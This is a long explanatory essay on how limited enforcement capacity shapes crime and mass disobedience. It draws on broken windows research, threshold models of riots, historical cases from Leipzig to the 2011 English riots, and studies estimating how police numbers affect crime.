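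According to the theory, disorder has two effects. Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach, in *Disorder, Social Control, and Opportunity*, describe one as a signal to offenders that social control is low. The other is that law-abiding residents stay indoors, so they no longer help prevent crime by watching the street, calling the police or telling teenagers to stop misbehaving. If the theory is right, disorder reduces enforcement capacity and attracts more violators, and both lower the risk of punishment.

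Wilson and Kelling thought that petty disorder could lead to serious crime, a much larger claim than the one the Groningen experiments tested. Harcourt and Ludwig (2006) noted in *Broken Windows* that New York, Chicago and Los Angeles had all adopted some version of the theory, mainly by enforcing minor laws more aggressively. Crime in New York fell after the city did so in the 1990s, but the timing alone does little to show that enforcement caused the drop. Police tend to make more arrests in districts where crime has recently surged, and crime in such districts often falls back even without extra enforcement.

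Harcourt and Ludwig re-examined the New York evidence and added a test that avoids this problem. In an experiment in five cities, about 4,600 low-income families in disorderly, high-crime public housing entered a lottery for vouchers to move to less disadvantaged and more orderly areas. If disorder in itself leads people to commit crimes, the families that moved should have offended less. Harcourt and Ludwig found no support for a simple link between disorder and crime in either set of evidence. The experiment is strong evidence about how individuals respond to their surroundings, but weaker evidence about whether a whole neighbourhood can decline, because the families moved while the neighbourhoods they left stayed as they were.

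Later figures from New York also gave the theory little support. Gelman (2016), in *Broken broken windows policy?*, quotes a report by the city's Department of Investigation on the 1.8 million summonses police issued for minor offences such as public drinking between 2010 and 2015. The investigators found no evidence of a clear and direct link between such enforcement and serious crime.

Many other studies compare neighbourhoods or survey their residents. *Looking Through Broken Windows*, a 2019 meta-analysis by O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh, combined 96 studies of how disorder affects residents' aggression and their attitudes to the neighbourhood, including fear of crime. It attributes the apparent effects on aggression and fear to the studies' design. According to Northeastern University (2019), where O'Brien works, many studies did not account for household income. Poor neighbourhoods tend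 to have more disorder and more crime, so a study that ignores poverty will find a link between the two even if neither causes the other.

This doesn't contradict the field experiments, because dropping a flyer is very different from attacking someone. Overall, the evidence fits a narrow version of the theory, in which visible disorder encourages petty violations, much better than the broad version, in which it leads to serious crime.

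Even so, some ways of policing disorder do reduce crime. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, reviewed evaluations of two broad approaches. In one, officers work with residents to deal with the causes of disorder at particular places, for example by getting an owner to secure an empty building. In the other, which the review calls aggressive order maintenance, officers make many arrests for minor offences. The review found no significant reduction in crime from this second approach. *Fixing the Right Broken Windows*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, summarises the review as favouring community and problem-solving work over arrest-driven tactics.

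Limited capacity may be part of the reason. Each arrest for public drinking takes an officer's time and adds to the courts' work, so a wave of them leaves less capacity for anything else. Securing an empty building removes the visible example without a trial. But it also removes a place to deal drugs, so a fall in crime afterwards doesn't prove that the broken windows had encouraged passers-by to break the law.

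### How enforcement spreads

People also learn from their neighbours' punishments. In Austria, households with a television had to pay a licence fee, and inspectors looked for those that had not registered. In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Rincke and Traxler (2011) used household records to study how inspections affected compliance among households that the inspectors had not visited. They relied on differences in snowfall, which hinders inspections but presumably has little effect on people's willingness to pay. Simply comparing districts would have been misleading, because inspectors may go where evasion is common.

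On average, every three detections led one additional household to comply. If inspectors caught 30 evaders, about 40 households would begin to pay, ten of them without a visit. These neighbours presumably heard about the inspections in conversation.

A later project reached a similar result without relying on the weather. The Hertie School's *Contagious compliance* describes a study of more than 500,000 households in rural Austria. It was based on a randomised trial in which the authorities sent letters to people they suspected of evading the fee. The letters made nearby evaders who had not received one more likely to start paying. This could reflect fear of inspection and punishment, imitation of neighbours who had started paying, or both.

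Traxler (2025) reviewed research on tax evasion, traffic violations and financial crime and found growing evidence that people adjust to enforcement that their neighbours, co-workers and other peers experience. This helps an overstretched agency somewhat, because it doesn't have to reach everyone in person. But a cut in enforcement can also affect people the agency would never have visited, because they no longer hear of anyone being caught.

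### Popitz on the value of ignorance

If people are more likely to break a rule when they know that others break it, ignorance may protect the rule. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued this in a 1968 essay on what he called the preventive effect of not knowing. According to *The Preventive Effect of Ignorance*, by Diekmann and colleagues, his hypothesis was that people underestimate how many others break the rules, and that this mistake keeps the rules stable. If every case of tax evasion, fare dodging, bribery and adultery came to light, the norms against them might lose their legitimacy and eventually collapse.

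The model of enforcement swamping gives another reason such a mistake could help. In the town of 100 people with varied gains and a capacity of 30, the tipping point is about 34 violators. If 50 people violate in one bad month and everyone learns the true number, they will see a three-in-five risk of punishment, 55 people will violate the next month, and the number will keep rising to about 66.

If they believe instead that only 30 people violated, they will think punishment is certain. Only 25 people will then violate, and the authorities can punish all of them. Punishment becomes certain because the residents acted on a mistaken belief that it already was.

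Diekmann and colleagues tested Popitz's hypothesis in a die-throwing experiment. The results support his claim that knowledge of violations can weaken a norm, even when punishment plays no part. But in a follow-up experiment, they found that the effect depended on how common people believed violations to be. Popitz's argument requires people to underestimate how common violations are, and they may do so for some offences but not others.

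Ignorance of the true number of violators does harm when people overestimate it. Suppose only 25 people in the same town are violating, but everyone believes the number is 60. They will think the risk of punishment is one in two, and more than 60 of them will violate, whereas the town would have stayed orderly if they had known the true number.

### Whether to publish violation rates

Tax offices, transport companies and regulators therefore face a dilemma over whether to publish violation rates. The public needs these figures to judge whether an agency is doing its job, and people who pay their taxes can fairly ask what evasion costs them. But if the true rate is higher than people think, would-be violators will learn from the same figures that many others break the rule and that the chance of punishment is small.

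Keizer criticised Dutch public-service advertisements that showed people behaving badly, because his research suggested that they encourage the behaviour they condemn. He recommended showing people who do the right thing (University of Groningen, 2010). A transport company could announce that 94% of passengers buy a ticket instead of complaining about the 6% who don't. It could also publicise the number of fare dodgers it catches, since the Austrian evidence suggests that more people comply when they hear about enforcement.

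Neither approach helps much when most people are violating. An agency in that position could withhold the figures until it has brought violations down. But voters who don't know that violations are rising have no reason to pay for more inspectors, so capacity stays fixed when it needs to grow. The figures may also leak. Many people would then revise their beliefs at the same time, which could start a cascade in which each group of new violators draws in the next.

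Withholding the figures also doesn't help with offences that people can see for themselves. A tax office may be able to hide the extent of evasion, but anyone walking down a street can count the illegally parked cars.

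## Threshold models of mass disobedience and sudden collapse

People differ in how many violators they need to see before they join in. One driver will park illegally after seeing one other car parked that way, while another waits until illegally parked cars fill the street. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) called this number a person's threshold, the point at which the benefits of joining first seem to that person to outweigh the drawbacks.

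Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

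Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 limits the riot to one participant. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else in the square will join a lone rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

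A survey of average attitudes would therefore not distinguish these crowds. Whether a riot spreads depends on how the thresholds are distributed, especially at the low end. If *r* is the share of people rioting now, the share rioting a moment later is *F*(*r*), the proportion whose thresholds are *r* or lower. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Granovetter found the same jump from a small riot to a large one when he replaced evenly spaced thresholds with a bell-shaped distribution. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. When it was below about 12.2, the riot ended with around six people or fewer, but just above that figure nearly everyone rioted. A wider spread gives more people thresholds near zero, and at the critical point there are just enough of them to bring in the large group with thresholds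 around 25.

Friendships can change whether a person joins a riot. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. He would normally stay out. But 20 of the others are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend influences him as much as two strangers. To him it is as if 63 people out of 120 were rioting, or 52.5%, so he joins. Friendships can also keep a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's team added friendships to simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter.

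### How diluted risk produces thresholds

Granovetter assumed that joining a riot becomes safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. The capacity model lets us calculate each person's threshold, the number of others who must be violating before that person joins. In the town where the authorities can punish ten violators and each of them loses 15, someone who gains *b* from violating will join when 15 × 10/*V* is less than *b*, where *V* is the number of violators, including the newcomer. A person who gains 10 waits for 15 others, a person who gains 5 waits for 30, and a person who gains 2 waits for 75. In general, if the sanction is *s* and the authorities can punish *K* violators, the threshold is *sK*/*b* for anyone whom certain punishment would deter, and 0 for anyone who gains more than *s*.

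These thresholds rise in proportion to the capacity to punish. If the town could punish 20 people, the person who gains 10 would wait for 30 others instead of 15.

The formula gives nobody in the original town a threshold between 1 and 9. The authorities can punish up to ten violators with certainty, so a person who fears certain punishment is no safer in a crowd of five. Diluted risk alone therefore can't produce Granovetter's chain, in which one rioter brings in a second and the second brings in a third. Something else has to bring the number of violators to ten before additional violators can dilute the risk.

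Conformity is one possible reason people join in once others have broken the law. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them didn't think it was right to steal cars or particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing status, and a boy who hung back once others had started risked ridicule. Boys in this position can have thresholds as low as one or two, and a larger police force may do little to raise them.

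More police can even lower some people's thresholds. Granovetter observed that a heavy contingent of officers makes rioting riskier for everyone but may also make it more attractive to people with strong political views. Some cautious people might join when half the crowd is rioting but leave when 90% is, because they expect the authorities to retaliate against so large a riot. If enough people behaved that way, participation could keep rising and falling.

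### Concealed opposition and surprise revolutions

People in a riot can see how many others have joined, but opponents of a repressive government may not know how many people agree with them. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that this uncertainty is why some revolutions surprise everyone.

In Kuran's model, people who publicly support the government or the opposition receive social rewards that grow with the size of the side they choose. Pretending to hold a view they privately reject, which Kuran called preference falsification, causes them discomfort. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people choose a side by weighing the rewards against the discomfort.

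A simple version shows how much opposition can stay hidden. Each person has a score from 0 to 1 for how much they privately dislike the government, and social rewards and honesty matter equally. A person opposes the government openly when their score plus the share of people they expect to oppose it openly is more than 1. If scores are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, everyone would vote against the government in a secret ballot, but nobody would speak up if people expected no open opposition.

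If an event leads people to expect that 12% will oppose the government openly, only 7% do, and the movement dies out. If they expect 15%, 17% do, and the share then grows to 22%, 41% and finally everybody. A rumour or a badly handled funeral might account for the difference between 12% and 15%, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would matter.

Kuran's main evidence is that informed people badly misjudged how close revolution was. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, predicted that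 his generation would not live to see the revolution.

After a revolution, people speak freely about old grievances, and historians can use these to explain why the government was bound to fall. Kuran thought this makes revolutions look far more predictable than they were.

Surprise is weak evidence of hidden opposition, though, because intelligence agencies could also have failed if many people really did change their minds in the final months. The order in which people changed sides is a better test. If people care only about social rewards, as in an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, the Shah's supporters should have deserted him as soon as they stood to gain from it. In Kuran's model, his sincere supporters should have held out longest, because they would have found it hardest to pretend to oppose him. Kuran noted that some of the Shah's supporters did hold out at great personal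 risk even after he had gone.

Because of whom they meet, opponents may also misjudge how many others agree with them. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, a simulation study from Germany, found that people in societies with little mobility systematically underestimate the potential for political change.

### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

In June 1953, 500,000 people took part in a mass revolt in East Germany, which the authorities put down violently with the help of Soviet tanks. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years, according to the political scientist Susanne Lohmann in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997).

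The protests that ended this silence grew out of weekly prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. On 25 September, several thousand people marched in the first of thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations, the last of which took place on 18 December. The crowd grew to about 70,000 by 9 October and over 100,000 a week later. It peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened.

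On 9 October, many marchers expected bloodshed. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. But the crowd was much larger than the local leaders had prepared for, and no clear order to use force came from Berlin. The local leaders held their men back. People who had stayed at home learned that they could march without being shot at.

The Leipzig march of October 1989 was partly a case of enforcement swamping, since the police could not have arrested 70,000 people. But the much larger East German revolt of 1953 was suppressed despite its size. The marchers in 1989 were safer because Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and East German officials were unwilling to order a massacre. Each marcher's risk therefore fell by more than the ratio of police to marchers would imply.

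Protests can also grow because people learn from them. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) treats 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as a cascade that made public some of what people had privately known about the regime. A citizen mistreated by officials may think her case is exceptional, but she learns otherwise when far more people march than she expected. A crowd of ordinary families is more informative than a crowd of known dissidents, who would have marched anyway.

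Lohmann attributed the gradual decline of the demonstrations to their falling value as a source of information. The lower risk to each marcher in a larger crowd does not explain the decline, because marching was safest once the regime had weakened. But by then people also had less to gain from marching, so the decline fits other explanations too.

In a later essay, Lohmann questioned Kuran's assumption that people join without regard to their effect on the outcome. In her example, ten people would each gain 1 if a regime fell, and at least three of them must revolt to bring it down. Each person knows only their own cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. They join if their chance of being the decisive third person exceeds that cost.

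The example has three equilibria. In one, nobody revolts. In another, each person has a 3.6% chance of revolting, and the regime almost always survives. In the third, that chance is 28%, and the regime falls slightly more than half the time. As in the town with limited enforcement, the same people can produce very different outcomes depending on what they expect of one another. Lohmann acknowledged that very large crowds are harder to explain this way, because one person among hundreds of thousands has almost no chance of changing the outcome.

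She was also sceptical about asking participants why they had marched. Researchers surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig about a year after the demonstrations, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. But by then they knew the protests had succeeded, and they might have remembered their beliefs differently if the revolt had failed.

### Swamping on purpose

Unlike the marchers in Leipzig, who wanted to avoid arrest, civil rights campaigners in Birmingham, Alabama, sought it. In the spring of 1963, they planned to fill the city's jails so that the police could no longer enforce segregation by arresting people. By the end of April they were running short of adults who could risk going to jail, so they turned to schoolchildren, who had no jobs to lose. On 2 May the police arrested hundreds of them. Within days, more than 2,000 demonstrators were in custody,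 and the authorities were using a fairground to hold those who would not fit in the jails.

In terms of the deterrence condition, the campaigners had made punishment bearable enough that many people would accept it even if it was certain. They could therefore recruit people without first needing a crowd large enough to lower each person's risk. Jail space limited the capacity to punish, and each arrest used up a place in a cell.

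The full jails forced the police to change tactics. On 3 May they turned fire hoses and dogs on the marchers, which required neither cells nor trials. Pictures of children under attack caused outrage across the country, and on 10 May the campaigners announced an agreement with local business leaders to begin desegregation. The agreement probably resulted from this outrage and the damage to trade, rather than directly from the full jails.

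Refusal to pay the British poll tax put more pressure on the courts than on the jails. The tax, introduced in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990, charged most adults in an area the same amount regardless of income. Millions of people did not pay, and campaigners claimed well over ten million. A council in England or Wales had to summon each non-payer before magistrates to establish the debt before it could send bailiffs or take money from wages. Summonses ran into the millions. Campaigners urged people to attend their hearings because a court could deal with hundreds of absent debtors at once, while each contested case took up more of the magistrates' time.

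English and Welsh courts could imprison people who wilfully refused to pay the poll tax, but they jailed only a tiny fraction of non-payers. In March 1991 the government announced that it would abolish the tax. Enforcement costs and lost revenue contributed to that decision, but so did a serious riot in London and the tax's unpopularity among voters who did pay. The number of non-payers also overstates deliberate resistance, because many people couldn't afford the bill. Councils went on pursuing arrears for years, so refusing to pay was less safe than it had seemed.

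Mass disobedience uses up jail cells and court time whether or not the rule deserves obedience, so a crowd can make segregation unenforceable in the same way as a fishing quota. Protecting good rules from swamping may therefore also make bad ones harder to resist.

### The English riots of August 2011

The riots of 2011 show in more detail what happens when police run short of officers. On 4 August, police in Tottenham, north London, shot and killed Mark Duggan. A protest two days later turned violent. According to *The rules of engagement* (2011), a review by the police inspectorate HMIC, disorder reached seven other London boroughs on 7 August and 22 boroughs on 8 August, when it also broke out in Birmingham, Nottingham and elsewhere.

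Police told HMIC that they need to outnumber rioters by three or five to one to arrest people and disperse a group, but need far fewer officers to hold a line and protect a street. In some places they therefore could not make any arrests, however many crimes they saw. The national plan for moving officers between forces allowed for three outbreaks at a time.

On the night of 8 August, London had about 6,000 officers on duty, including 1,900 with public-order duties, according to Police Professional's *Mayor backs MPS over London riots as full costs emerge*. Spread evenly over 22 boroughs, those 1,900 would be 86 per borough, enough to disperse a group of fewer than 30 people. Commanders would not have spread them evenly, and ordinary officers could help, but looters in many places had good reason to think they would not be caught.

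What people saw the police do also mattered, because an officer waiting for reinforcements looks much the same to a looter as one who has given up. John Drury, a psychologist who studied the riots, concluded that officers who held back seemed unable to act, which emboldened people more than the police had expected (Police Professional, *Study shows ‘missed opportunity to strangle the 2011 riots in their infancy’*).

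Diluted risk explains the spread within London better than the spread beyond it. London outside the City relies on one police force, so a riot in Tottenham leaves fewer officers for Croydon. Birmingham has its own force, which had prepared about 175 public-order officers the day before trouble began there. The force sent some help to other areas, but news from London probably mattered more. In 1981, three months passed between the Brixton riot and large riots in other English cities.

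More police seem to have helped end the 2011 London riots. Eaton (2011), in *Cameron promises “16,000 officers tonight”*, reported that after the worst night the prime minister promised 16,000 officers in London for the next. London was largely quiet that night, while rioting broke out in Manchester and Salford. The Week's *How the 2011 London riots unfolded* cites research that identified the greater police presence as the main factor in persuading people to stay at home. The rioting in Manchester supports this explanation, since a general loss of enthusiasm for rioting would have shown there too.

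The risk of punishment also turned out to be much higher than it looked on the night. *Does tougher sentencing deter crime?* (Jaitman and Machin, 2014) puts the number of participants at 13,000 to 15,000 and the number of arrests by September 2012 at 4,600. If the two figures cover the same events, about one participant in three was eventually arrested. Detectives can study camera footage for a year after a riot that lasts a few nights. Rioters were responding to the officers they could see and probably didn't think about those who would review the footage later.

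Courts also punished rioters more severely than usual. They were almost three times as likely to send rioters straight to custody as they had been to send similar offenders there for the same offences a year earlier. Rioters' prison sentences were about two months longer, compared with a previous average of 13 months.

Bell, Jaitman and Machin (2014), in *Crime deterrence*, used these unexpected sentences to study whether harsher punishment deters crime. In the six months after the riots, the kinds of crime rioters had committed fell across London, including in areas that had seen no rioting. Other crimes rose slightly, which suggests some offenders switched to offences that carried the usual penalties. If the fall had come only from locking up active criminals, other crimes should have fallen too.

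The shift between offences is good evidence that people responded to punishment, but it is less clear that they responded to the length of the sentences. They learned from heavy news coverage that courts were being harsh, but also that police were identifying thousands of rioters. A would-be burglar who stayed at home might have feared a longer sentence or thought he was more likely to be caught. The study also concerns ordinary crime after order had returned, so it doesn't show that tougher sentences would have stopped people from joining a riot already under way.

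### The fall of Bangladesh's government in 2024

The collapse of Bangladesh's government in 2024 fits some parts of these models better than others. In July, students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for relatives of people who fought in the 1971 war of independence. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and the protests turned into a demand that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. On 5 August, huge crowds defied a curfew and marched on the capital, Dhaka. The army did not stop them, and Hasina fled to India after fifteen years in power.

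A threshold model fits both the speed of the collapse and its ending, when the crowd grew too large for the forces willing to confront it. Kuran's account fits less well. Few people predicted in June that the government would fall by August, but opposition to it was already public. Its opponents had held large rallies in the two previous years and boycotted the election in January.

The events of July are the hardest to explain by simple deterrence. The killings made protesting more dangerous, so thresholds should have risen and crowds should have shrunk. Instead, many people joined because they were angry about the killings. Granovetter had allowed for this when he wrote that a show of force can make joining more attractive to some people. But this means that thresholds changed during the events, so even a perfect measurement of them in June would have given the wrong forecast for August.

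### Measuring thresholds before the event

Critics can fairly object that a threshold model can explain any outcome after the fact, since it can attribute a riot that spreads to closely spaced thresholds and one that stops to a gap between them. Granovetter accepted that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. He also thought a person's threshold depends on the situation, so it may differ from one riot to the next.

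The model assumes that people's behaviour depends on what others do, so it is of little use if most people's thresholds are 0% or 100%. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. An observer might think they were copying one another, although everyone was responding to the rain. Similarly, if a thousand householders water their lawns on the first hot Saturday of a hose ban, it could look like a cascade even though each of them is responding to the heat.

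Granovetter suggested estimating thresholds in one place and using them to predict behaviour in another. If someone is the twentieth person in a village to adopt something new, their threshold is roughly 19. Researchers can then work out how thresholds vary with education, age and other traits, and use the pattern to forecast adoption in villages that have not yet had the chance to adopt. The estimate is rough because the twentieth person might have been willing to adopt after only five others, but heard about it later.

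In 1977, David Dozier tested a threshold model on records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted the outcomes in the other five. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when personal characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions almost exactly right. Some of those characteristics could not have been measured before the women decided, so this was not a true forecast. Adopting contraception is also a much slower and safer choice than joining a riot, so the results may not carry over to riots.

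Even if researchers could measure thresholds perfectly, whether a particular crowd riots would still depend heavily on chance. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and a crowd of 100 gathers at random. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0%, in which case nobody riots. There is a further 14% chance that the crowd includes one person with a threshold of 0% but nobody with a threshold of 1%, in which case one person riots alone. About half of all crowds in this city would therefore have at most one rioter, while others drawn from the same population could start a large riot.

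## What changes in police numbers reveal about capacity

Enforcement swamping can occur only if people break rules more often when the risk of punishment falls. If they do, crime should drop when a city hires more police officers. Comparing cities with large and small police forces is a poor test of this, because cities with a lot of crime also tend to have a lot of police. As Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police on Crime* (2003) points out, naive comparisons therefore tend to make it look as if police cause crime.

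Following one city over time doesn't solve the problem, because more police can coincide with more crime even if the new officers prevent some of it. If a council sees robberies rising and recruits 50 officers, robberies may still be rising when the officers start work.

Researchers avoid this problem with quasi-experiments, which use changes in police numbers caused by something unrelated to crime, such as an election or the rules of a grant. They usually report the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime that follows a 1% increase in police. An elasticity of −0.5 means that 10% more police leads to about 5% less crime.

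### Elections and a programming error

American politicians like to look tough on crime before an election, which gives them a reason to hire police. Police forces in large cities grew by about 2% in years when voters chose a mayor or governor and not at all in other years, according to NBER's *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System*. Levitt (1997), in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police*, used this pattern to study 59 large cities between 1970 and 1992. If elections affect crime only through police hiring, any fall in crime that follows the election cycle must come from the extra officers. Levitt concluded that police substantially reduce violent crime and have a smaller effect on property crime.

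McCrary (2019), in *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?*, revisits his 2002 correction to this result. Levitt's computer program gave more weight to crimes whose numbers vary widely from year to year, such as murder, when it should have given them less. The published elasticity for murder was −3.05, meaning 10% more police would cut murders by about 30%, and it looked precise. With the right weights, the estimate hardly changed but its margin of error more than doubled. The elasticity for all violent crime shrank from −1.39 to −0.79, with a plausible range from −2.0 to 0.4, so 10% more police might cut violent crime by 20% or raise it by 4%. The estimate for property crime was zero.

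Elections explained only about 2% of the variation in police growth. That was too little to give a useful answer, though the idea behind the study was reasonable.

### Federal hiring grants

A 1994 law created the Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) programme, which paid three-quarters of the cost of new officers. William Evans and Emily Owens (2007) found that, across 2,074 cities, each officer the programme funded added about 0.7 officers to the local force. Cities presumably used the rest of the money to pay for officers they would have employed anyway. The extra officers reduced violent crime, by about 1% for each 1% increase in police numbers.

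This design can mislead because cities may seek grants when they expect trouble, or win them because they have good plans for reducing crime. In *More COPS, Less Crime*, Mello (2018) dealt with this by comparing applicants. In 2009 the federal economic stimulus raised the programme's budget to $1 billion, and officials scored each application on the city's finances and crime. Only cities scoring above a cutoff received grants. Mello followed 4,327 cities and towns from 2004 to 2014 and found that police numbers and crime had followed similar trends in the two groups before the grants.

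After 2009, police numbers in the cities above the cutoff rose by 3.2% relative to the others, and the cost of crime to victims fell by 3.5%. The elasticities were about −1.3 for violent crime and −0.8 for property crime. Results were similar but less precise for cities very close to the cutoff, where getting the money was largely a matter of luck. Philip Cook and colleagues also studied these grants, using only the jump at the cutoff, and estimated an elasticity of −4.4 for violent crime, but that estimate is too uncertain to be much use.

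Weisburst (2019), in *Safety in Police Numbers*, studied nearly 7,000 municipalities and accounted for cities' decisions to apply. She estimated that a 10% increase in police reduced violent crime by 13% and property crime by 7%, which was close to Mello's estimates.

Mello also found that extra police had about twice as much effect in cities where unemployment had risen most during the recession as in cities where it had risen least. He suggested that the harder-hit cities had employed too few officers because they lacked money. This is consistent with an extra officer mattering most where capacity is short, although cities in recession differ from prosperous ones in many other ways.

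### Counting the officers

For years researchers assumed that older studies had found police to have little effect on crime because cities hire police when crime is rising. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary argued in 2018 that bad data were also an important part of the explanation. According to the FBI's figures, New York had 37,240 officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004. The city's own records show 36,700 for 2003, so the force did not actually lose nearly a quarter of its officers that year.

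Errors in recorded police numbers make police look less effective than they are. If the recorded number of officers falls by a quarter because of an error and crime stays the same, an analyst will conclude that losing officers does little harm. These errors matter most in studies of yearly changes, because the actual size of a police force changes slowly and much of the recorded change is error.

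Chalfin and McCrary compared the FBI's police numbers with a separate count by the Census Bureau. The two counts agreed closely about which cities had large forces, but when one showed a force growing by 10%, the other showed growth of only about 2% on average. Using only the changes that appeared in both, they got elasticities four or five times as large as the uncorrected ones. Their method doesn't correct for cities hiring police in response to crime, so if that distorts the results, the true effect is probably larger.

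Here are the estimates from four designs. In one of them, Levitt used firefighter hiring to predict police hiring. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| What changed or measured police numbers | Violent crime | Murder | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election timing, corrected | −0.79 (−1.99 to 0.41) | −3.03 (−7.01 to 0.95) | 0.00 (−0.67 to 0.67) |
| Firefighter hiring | −0.44 (−0.89 to 0.01) | −0.91 (−1.56 to −0.26) | −0.50 (−0.97 to −0.03) |
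| Federal grants, 1990–2001 | −0.99 (−1.64 to −0.34) | −0.84 (−1.76 to 0.08) | −0.26 (−0.57 to 0.05) |
| Two counts of officers, 1960–2010 | −0.34 (−0.54 to −0.14) | −0.67 (−1.14 to −0.20) | −0.17 (−0.29 to −0.05) |

The gap between the last two rows may come more from the period studied than from the method. When Chalfin and McCrary limited their analysis to 1990–2001, their elasticities were −0.83 for violent crime and −0.31 for property crime, close to those of Evans and Owens.

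### Crimes prevented per officer

An elasticity is easier to judge when converted into a number of crimes. In 2010, the 242 large cities that Chalfin and McCrary studied had 263 officers and 286 robberies for every 100,000 residents. Adding one officer to those 263 is an increase of 0.38%. Chalfin and McCrary's elasticity for robbery is −0.56, so robberies would fall by 0.21%, or about 0.6 a year. By the same calculation, one more officer would prevent about one violent crime and two or three property crimes a year. It would take about 40 more officers to prevent one murder a year.

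Other estimates are several times higher. *Discussion of Mello (2018)* (Zidar, 2018) gives Mello's results as 4.3 violent crimes and 15.4 property crimes prevented per officer. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) puts the total at 18 to 24 serious crimes. The estimates differ partly because crime was low in 2010, so the same percentage cut prevented fewer crimes. But the percentage estimates also differ, so a council can be fairly confident that hiring an officer will reduce crime, but not about how much.

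### Sudden deployments

Hiring officers takes months, and other things change in the meantime, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the extra police. After a terrorist attack or warning, extra police can be on the street within days, for reasons unrelated to ordinary theft.

In July 1994, a bomb destroyed the main Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. The government soon posted guards around the clock at Jewish and Muslim institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) compared car thefts on guarded and unguarded blocks in three neighbourhoods. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about three-quarters relative to the rest, but the guards had no clear effect even two blocks away.

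Klick and Tabarrok (2005) studied Washington, D.C., where police worked extra shifts whenever the national terror alert rose to "high". In the district around the National Mall, crime fell by about 15% on high-alert days. They estimated, without counting officers, that police presence rose by about 50%, which implies an elasticity of crime to police presence of −0.3. Car theft fell most, with an elasticity of −0.84, while violent crime showed no measurable change.

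After the London bombings of July 2005, police hours in the central boroughs rose by about a third for six weeks. Mirko Draca, Stephen Machin and Robert Witt (2011) estimated that each 10% increase in police hours reduced crime by 3 to 4% (an elasticity of between −0.3 and −0.4). Crime went back up abruptly when the extra police left, whereas passengers returned to the Underground gradually. This suggests that crime didn't fall just because frightened people stayed at home and left thieves with fewer victims.

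These studies are the most convincing evidence that people respond to the presence of police, but they are less useful for predicting what a larger force would do. As Mello notes, they typically cover a single city each, and the increases in policing are not ones a city could realistically sustain. Thieves may also have moved to other streets. A guard outside a synagogue makes punishment very likely on one block, but we can infer little from that about a city where the same officer has to cover fifty blocks.

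Displacement seems less of a problem for permanent hiring. When Chalfin and McCrary analysed whole metropolitan areas instead of cities, the effects were if anything slightly larger. If criminals had simply moved to the suburbs, the effects would have been smaller.

### Less serious crime, more minor arrests

More police could reduce crime by deterring people or by locking up those who offend. Chalfin and colleagues used federal grants and a comparison of two police counts to study 242 cities between 1981 and 2018. They found that each extra officer led to 1 to 1.6 fewer arrests for serious crimes a year. If police had cut crime mainly by putting more offenders in prison, those arrests should have risen. The result fits Kleiman's hope that a country could have both less crime and less punishment, at least for serious offences.

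A larger force did not solve a measurably higher share of homicides, which seems odd if a higher risk of being caught deterred people. One explanation is that officers deter people by being present. A man who sees a patrol car and keeps his gun in his pocket has responded to the risk of arrest, but there is no homicide for the police to solve. The risk that matters for deterrence includes the risk of arrest for crimes people decide not to commit, which police records leave out.

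Chalfin and colleagues estimated that cities prevent one homicide for every 10 to 17 officers they hire, at a cost of $1.6 million to $2.7 million. The hiring saved roughly equal numbers of Black and White residents, but relative to population the effect was twice as large for Black residents.

Each additional officer also made 7 to 22 more arrests a year for minor offences such as disorderly conduct, drinking in public and possessing drugs. Black residents gain most from the fall in homicides, but relative to population, the increase in arrests for drug possession and liquor offences was also two and a half to three times as large for them as for White residents. The gap with non-Hispanic White residents may be wider, because the arrest data count most Hispanic people as White.

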